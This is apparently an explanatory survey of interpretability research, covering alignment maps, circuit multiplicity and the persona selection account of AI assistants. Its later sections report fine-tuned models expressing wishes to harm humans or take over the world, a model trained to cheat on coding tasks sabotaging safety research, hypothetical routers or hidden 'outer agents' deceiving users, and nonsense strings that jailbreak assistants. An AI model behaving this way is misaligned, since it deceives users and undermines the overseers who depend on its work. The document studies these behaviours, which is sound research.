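Each layer's activations determine which input the network received, because no layer loses information. The map can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and output the algorithm's intermediate value as if the layer had stored it. After a swap, the map calculates what the algorithm would now produce and sets the activations to values that make the network produce the same result. The network itself only has to preserve its input and produce the answer.

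The network that counts ones does not meet the second assumption, because different inputs can give the same count, so the theorem does not apply to it. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer language model with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which name the sentence repeats. With a complex non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 100 percent even in models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with two small trained models that had never learned the task.

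A larger model with 410 million weights began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the model had learned anything. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

The maps did not always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of items were either both matched or both mismatched. A complex map reached more than 80 percent IIA on an untrained network, but every map stayed at around 50 percent for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. In the sentence task, IIA was low on names that were not in the map's training data, which is strong evidence that the map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable.

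### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. If we call these temperatures "red", "green" and "amber", the rock goes through the same states as a traffic light program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments like this to show that a loose enough definition of "implementing a program" makes the idea trivial.

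David Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would happen under other conditions. For example, a traffic light may have a pedestrian button that would change what happens next if pressed. A physical system implements the program only if separate parts correspond to the program's variables and affect one another as the program specifies, and the rock has no part that works like the button.

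Geiger and colleagues consider Sutter's theorem a stronger version of the old argument, because the aligned networks pass causal tests that the rock fails. They are willing to accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since researchers can use the map to control it. But they argue that a statement of this kind can be true without explaining anything. Researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a map that fits only the cases used to build it doesn't help them do that.

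The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, so that the theorem no longer applies. Linear maps may also suit real networks, because later layers can easily extract information stored as a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variations of a task.

But the assumption that the network is linear can be false. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks that stored the order of symbols in the size of their activations, which no linear map can separate properly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps can also give too high a score. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. They intuitively prefer linear maps for the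 sentence task but admit that they cannot formally justify this.

Researchers who restrict the maps they allow therefore need other checks too. They can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, where a high score would show that the score comes from the map and not from anything the network learned. They can also test the map on names, numbers or topics left out of its training data. These checks would have exposed the misleading results in the sentence task, and neither requires assuming that the network stores everything linearly.

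### One model analysed thousands of ways

Explanations can also multiply because researchers make different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for the same sentence task in GPT-2 Small. The study varied seven choices:

- the objective used to find a circuit
- the method of ablation
- the way of corrupting the prompts
- the measure of a circuit's quality
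- the threshold that sets its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. One objective crashed whenever it ran, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement described whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how large the circuit was.

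Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mainly in early layers (41.1 percent), and the next most common was that it came from a small circuit mainly in late layers (28.5 percent). Standardising one choice did not reduce the disagreement much.

| What the two analyses have in common | How often their statements differ |
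|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Method of ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure of quality | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The circuits still carried some information. Under the conditions in the last row, randomly assembled circuits gave different statements 38.2 percent of the time.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits differed in structure but behaved the same. Half of all pairs shared no more than about 4 percent of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts on average, but circuits with unrelated errors would agree almost as often. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

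This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently, but weaker evidence that many good explanations compete. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on about 51 percent of prompts, barely better than guessing between the two names. Many of these probably survived because over half of the 7,561 combinations judged circuits by *comprehensiveness*, which measures the damage from removing a circuit rather than what the circuit can do alone. Circuits of the most accurate sizes were right on about 95 percent of prompts and agreed on about 92 percent. Their kappa was also low, but it mostly reflected whether they made their rare mistakes on the same prompts.

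"Early layers" and "late layers" could also both be correct, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A computation may start in early layers and finish in late ones. Removing an early component could then damage it, while restoring a few late components could be enough to repair it. Two analysts who used different tests would be describing different stages of one process. A regulator who read only one of the statements would still be misled. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale plans to replicate it on a second model but has not yet done so.

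### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits that look different can be the same mechanism. They studied five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They built the sequences from words in four frequency ranges, plus a mixed set, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

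The circuits differed, and those for rare words tended to be larger. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference in how the models copy rare and common words *phantom specialization*. Connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also worked.

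The search procedure probably causes much of the variation between circuits. It removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal if the output barely changes. In the pair network with the input 1 1 1, for example, it can remove the first two units it tries but must keep the third, so the order of the search determines the circuit. In a large network, slightly different examples can also change which circuit the search finds. Repeated searches within one frequency range also gave different circuits.

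A method that never found real differences would have given the same result, so Makou and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these transformers, separate ablations had confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the method detected the difference. It could still miss specialization at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component. A common shortcut, keeping every connection that leaves a selected component instead of only the selected connections, would have hidden the pattern. It raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

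This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mahale's result. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method and its settings the same, and their circuits preserved most of the model's ability. Mahale changed the method and the definition of a good circuit, and used a different family of search methods. When Makou and colleagues tried a method from a family similar to Mahale's on the larger models, it recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while their own method recovered 79 to 99 percent. Circuits that do the task well may be interchangeable even if circuits that pass weaker tests are not.

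### Testing for equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks work the same way before anyone has explained either. In this test, called *Congruity*, they first make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks. Activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other.

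If the two networks share a mechanism, neither comparison should win consistently. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which variants of the same network are more alike, the score is

1 − |2*p* − 1|

The score is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when variants of the same network are always more alike.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had written six methods for this by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. All the transformers were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy did not distinguish the methods. Networks with the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

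They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in a family share much of their design, which could also make their activations similar.

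Sun and Toneva hope that people could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. For language models, however, the test requires a circuit to identify which parts can be safely changed, so an unreliable circuit would make the test unreliable. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it names parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, slightly above the average within the sorting group.

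### Harmless and harmful multiplicity

Two explanations can differ harmlessly if they make the same predictions under every intervention and on every input that matters for the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same experimental results. The difference is harmful when the explanations predict different results in a case that someone cares about.

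The difference between two explanations can matter for one purpose and not for another. At the clinic, it doesn't matter which drug has the larger effect as long as everybody takes both, but it does matter to a patient who is allergic to one of them. Explanations based on either of two redundant circuits may correctly predict what an undamaged network does. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about both circuits, because disabling one would leave the other working.

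The clock and pizza explanations of modular addition predict the same answers for an undamaged network, but different errors if researchers remove all but one of its circles. Researchers can settle such a disagreement by testing a case where the predictions differ. That case may be a sentence with new names for an aligned map, or an ablation of parts that are irrelevant under only one explanation for a circuit.

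If researchers cannot find such a case, they can report what the surviving explanations have in common. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections selected in most runs. Mahale proposes accepting a statement for regulatory use only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses produces it. The most common statement about GPT-2 had 41.1 percent support, while the loosest requirement was 80 percent.

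Agreement among analyses is not enough to show that an explanation is right. In Mahale's study, all circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because they touched every component in the model.

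## How should the persona account of AI assistants be judged?

Researchers can check an explanation of how a small network adds by running every possible input, but they can't do this for an AI assistant because nobody can list all the conversations it might have. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) nevertheless offer a general account of how assistants behave, in which an assistant is a character played by a language model. They work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They don't claim the idea is new, and others had discussed it since 2022.

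### What the account claims

Developers train an assistant in two stages. During *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. Many documents are stories, speeches or arguments between people, so predicting them well requires simulating many characters, or *personas*. The resulting *base model* can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" to continue. During *post-training*, developers adjust the model's weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful.

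Marks and colleagues claim that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learns in pre-training. They recommend predicting what an assistant will do by asking what this character would do. They do not claim that the character explains everything, that it is the same in every context, or that post-training teaches nothing new.

The base model has a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example makes characters who would have responded that way more probable and the others less probable. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works when an example shows the Assistant putting a security flaw in a user's code.

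| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing this code | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 28% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 56% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% |

After one example, malice is about 16 times as probable as before, but still less probable than carelessness. After ten, malice would be almost certain. But if a malicious character had only a 10 percent chance of writing this code, ten examples would nearly rule malice out. The account therefore makes no definite prediction about insecure code until somebody estimates these chances.

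### The evidence from training and from features

The best-known evidence for the persona account is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code that contained security flaws for no apparent reason. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. According to the persona account, this happened because someone who sabotages code is more likely to have other bad traits. In a follow-up experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

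The instructions in the training examples also matter. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on essentially the same code does not make the model broadly misaligned. Anthropic's short summary of the account, *The persona selection model*, describes a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts asked it to cheat. The persona account explains the difference easily, because doing what a user asks is not a sign of malice. A simpler explanation, that the model learns to cheat only on request, would account for its good behavior otherwise, but not for why training it to cheat without a request led to sabotage and talk of world domination.

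Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the network, using sparse autoencoders to look for patterns, or *features*, linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. One feature became more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it made misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. This is good evidence that fine-tuning makes use of something the model learned in pre-training, though the feature's name depends on which texts they examined.

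Marks and colleagues warn that evidence that post-training reuses existing features may be one-sided, because reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers may therefore find mostly reused features even if new ones are important. In one study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model, but that share doesn't measure how much those features affect behaviour.

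### Who or what is in control?

The account leaves open whether an assistant's goals all belong to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. In the *operating system* picture, the network only simulates characters and has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, the network is an *outer agent*, often drawn as a monster wearing a mask, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might stop in an unusual situation.

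In the *router* picture, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character the network plays. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged. The network could learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch characters when that estimate gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

A router could also deceive users without any character lying. In an example from the same post, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who doesn't know, when asked about the Games. The table shows how researchers might tell these two possibilities apart.

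| Test | Alice lies | The model switches to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 2024 Olympics | Denies knowing | Denies knowing |
| Ask about the Olympics and a 2022 event in one question | Should know about the 2022 event | May not know about either |
| Apply a probe trained to detect lying characters | Should detect a lie | Should detect nothing |

A reader of the post suggested a test like the one in the last row. Someone who asked only about the Olympics would see the same denial in both cases, no matter how often they asked.

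The broader pictures are just as hard to tell apart in ordinary conversations. Post-training rewards replies that a helpful character would give, and these could come from a simulated helpful character, a router that selects such a character, or an outer agent that hides its goals. The pictures' predictions differ more in situations unlike post-training, where a router may fail to choose a suitable character and an outer agent may no longer have a reason to pretend.

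### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues tried one such situation. In their prompt, the user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the assistant performs. In one version, heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The user's message stops just before the result, and the language model has to predict the next word.

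Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. The researchers paired each of five tasks that it prefers with each of five that it tries to avoid, then swapped heads and tails, which made 50 variants. Across these, the post-trained model gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base model usually gave each outcome about 50 percent.

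The missing word belongs to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect that word if the network simply simulates whoever is speaking. But the result is compatible with each picture. In the operating system picture, the Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters. An outer agent may have acquired the same preferences as the Assistant. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't explain the result under the router picture, but the router might have selected the Assistant when it should have selected the user. They take the result as evidence against the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor, but think it does little to decide between the other pictures.

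### Prediction and accommodation

A commenter on the post objected that it could have explained most of its evidence equally well if the results had been the opposite. For example, if training on insecure code had not made models malicious, supporters of the account could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so there was no reason to expect malice.

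One author replied that the training data do not look like ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file, although nobody asked for this. If the training had not caused emergent misalignment, the author would not have considered that strong evidence against the account, but thought it would have been absurd to count it as support. The commenter conceded that the result with bird names would be harder to reinterpret, but still thought only a prediction recorded in advance could rule out hindsight.

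This dispute is about *prediction* and *accommodation*. A theory predicts a result if its supporters can derive it without already knowing it, and accommodates a result if they choose their assumptions to fit it. Accommodation is weaker evidence because people can usually find some assumptions that work, as with the invented chances of writing insecure code. This freedom to choose matters more than whether the theory or the result came first. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit long after astronomers had measured it, but his formula had no number he could adjust to fit. Judged by the usual explanatory virtues, the persona account is strong on unification, since one idea covers bird names and sabotage, but weaker on being hard to vary.

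The reply is consistent, though it may sound one-sided. An observation can strongly support a theory even if its absence would have counted only weakly against it. Suppose the persona account gives emergent misalignment a 60 percent chance, and a rival theory gives it 5 percent because it holds that fine-tuning teaches only the trained task. Observing emergent misalignment then favours the persona account by 12 to 1, while not observing it would have favoured the rival by only about 2.4 to 1 (95 to 40). But the calculation depends on the 60 percent, which is hard to estimate fairly once everyone knows the result.

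Some later evidence for the account is weaker. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support because probes detect emotions as well in base models as in instruction-tuned models. But any theory in which post-training leaves most of the network unchanged would predict this. An outer agent would also have reason to keep representations of emotion, because they help it predict what people will do.

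### When is an error just a bug?

Assistants also make mistakes that few human characters would. Some models rank 9.11 above 9.9 or miscount the letters in a word. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it was incorrect and then, in the same reply, that it was correct.

Marks and colleagues suspect that such behaviour comes from limited ability or from bugs in the simulation. They compare it to a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50 °C. Whether the story's author intended the mistake or did not know better, the author is still trying to portray a character. The claim would be evidence against the persona account only if it had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message.

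The comparison is reasonable, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour is a bug, nothing an assistant does can count against the account. Blaming an unseen fault is sometimes justified, but the fault should have effects that researchers can look for, as astronomers looked for Vulcan.

Bugs in the network can cause such errors. If a network can't count letters, it should miscount them whichever character it plays. An error that only the Assistant makes would need another explanation. For the 3 + 5 case, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network models the Assistant as knowledgeable but also as likely to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. If so, the contradiction should disappear when the user asks for the sum instead.

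Researchers have also found strings of near-nonsense that make assistants comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think these strings corrupt the network's simulation of the assistant character, while a commenter suggested that they might instead change the traits the network attributes to the character. The researchers who found the strings searched for ones that make the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". If the strings work only by producing that opening, replacing it with a refusal should cancel their effect. Tests like these could show that a bug in the simulation is real, and could also show that the persona account is wrong.

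### Tests since February 2026

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the coin-flip experiment with 13 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model received 400 variants, which also changed the order of the tasks. Nguyen measured *bias* as the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores zero.

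The base models stayed close to zero. Most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and the bias generally grew with size within each family. In Qwen 2.5 14B the bias was 0.66, meaning the model gave the harmless outcome an 83 percent chance. One small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful task, for unknown reasons.

Nguyen also tested models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical, sports or financial advice. The fine-tuning reduced the bias in the Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on the sports or financial advice reversed it. The users in the training data made only ordinary requests, so the data gave no evidence that users prefer harmful tasks. The bias therefore seems to change with the Assistant.

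These results are compatible with two explanations. The Assistant's traits may leak into the user's words, or post-training may have given the whole predictor preferences that no longer belong to a character. Nguyen proposes training models to play different characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. That may not be enough, since such training could also change the predictor's own preferences. A stronger test would train one network to play two characters with opposite preferences, switching between them on a cue. If the bias reversed with the cue, it would belong to the active character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows how to find suitable characters. It measured one model's preferences among 500 tasks under 15 character descriptions, then selected those whose preferences clearly differed.

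*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. The stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant, so the rule that training examples are evidence about its character does not clearly predict this result. The result fits better with the looser claim that the Assistant and human characters share representations.

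*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined this reuse of representations by taking directions for traits such as "evil" from 17 stages of a model's pre-training and adding them to the activations of post-trained versions. According to *Story Imprinting*, such directions appear early in pre-training and still work after post-training. This shows that they can control the Assistant, but not that the model ordinarily uses them, since adding a direction, like patching, may activate a normally dormant pathway.

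### Selection or damage?

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that training a network on insecure code both selects a darker character and damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct.

Models from four families answered 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, with every question repeated ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of answers before fine-tuning and in 73 percent after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the share, but only to 48 percent. Consistency across repeated answers, by one measure, fell by 75 percent on average with insecure code and 60 percent with secure code, so most of this loss came from fine-tuning in general.

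Costa and Vicente also looked inside one Qwen model. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions the characters vary in:

(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)² / (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Moving every character equally towards a villain would not change the ratio, so a fall is evidence of something more than a uniform shift. In the last layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5 percent, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was half a percentage point. This is weak evidence of damage, since there was one training run for each kind of code.

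The two explanations are compatible, and the "toxic persona" feature fits both. The feature could be active because the network is playing a villain or because it no longer keeps its characters apart. Costa and Vicente suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, that would show that a network can select a malicious character without losing its ability to keep characters apart.

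### Predictions that would separate the rivals

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) recommends testing a persona explanation by intervening on the persona, or by using any intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. The table gives rough predictions for three experiments.

| Experiment | Operating system | Router | Outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
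| Repeat the coin flip with two characters who have opposite preferences | Bias follows the active character | Bias follows the character the router selects | Bias stays the same if it comes from the agent |
| Reward engagement, then prevent the model from switching characters | The character still seeks engagement | Much of the effect disappears | The agent finds another way to seek engagement |
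| Use the assistant in a setting very unlike its training | It acts as the character would | It may choose an unsuitable character | It may pursue its own goals out of character |

An outer agent that was good at pretending could imitate the behaviour in any of these cells. People who believe in such an agent would therefore need to say in advance what it wants and when this should become visible.

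The basic persona account also needs predictions made in advance. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much researchers can learn about a post-trained model's behaviour by questioning its base model. Researchers could use the same approach to estimate how likely different characters are to write a certain kind of insecure code, publish a prediction of how training on that code will affect the model, and only then fine-tune it. This would replace the invented numbers with measured ones that nobody could adjust afterwards.

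Another useful comparison is between the fine-tuned model and a *told copy*, which is the model before fine-tuning, given the training examples in its prompt. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes the told copy for a related question. If the examples work only as evidence about the Assistant, reading them should change the copy's behaviour in much the same way as training on them changes the model's. Researchers would first have to show that the copy can use such information on another task, because a small model may not be able to.

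Even if the account passes a test, the result might not apply to later assistants. Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and may make future models less like the characters they learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful that year, but they call this an intuition and report no measurement.
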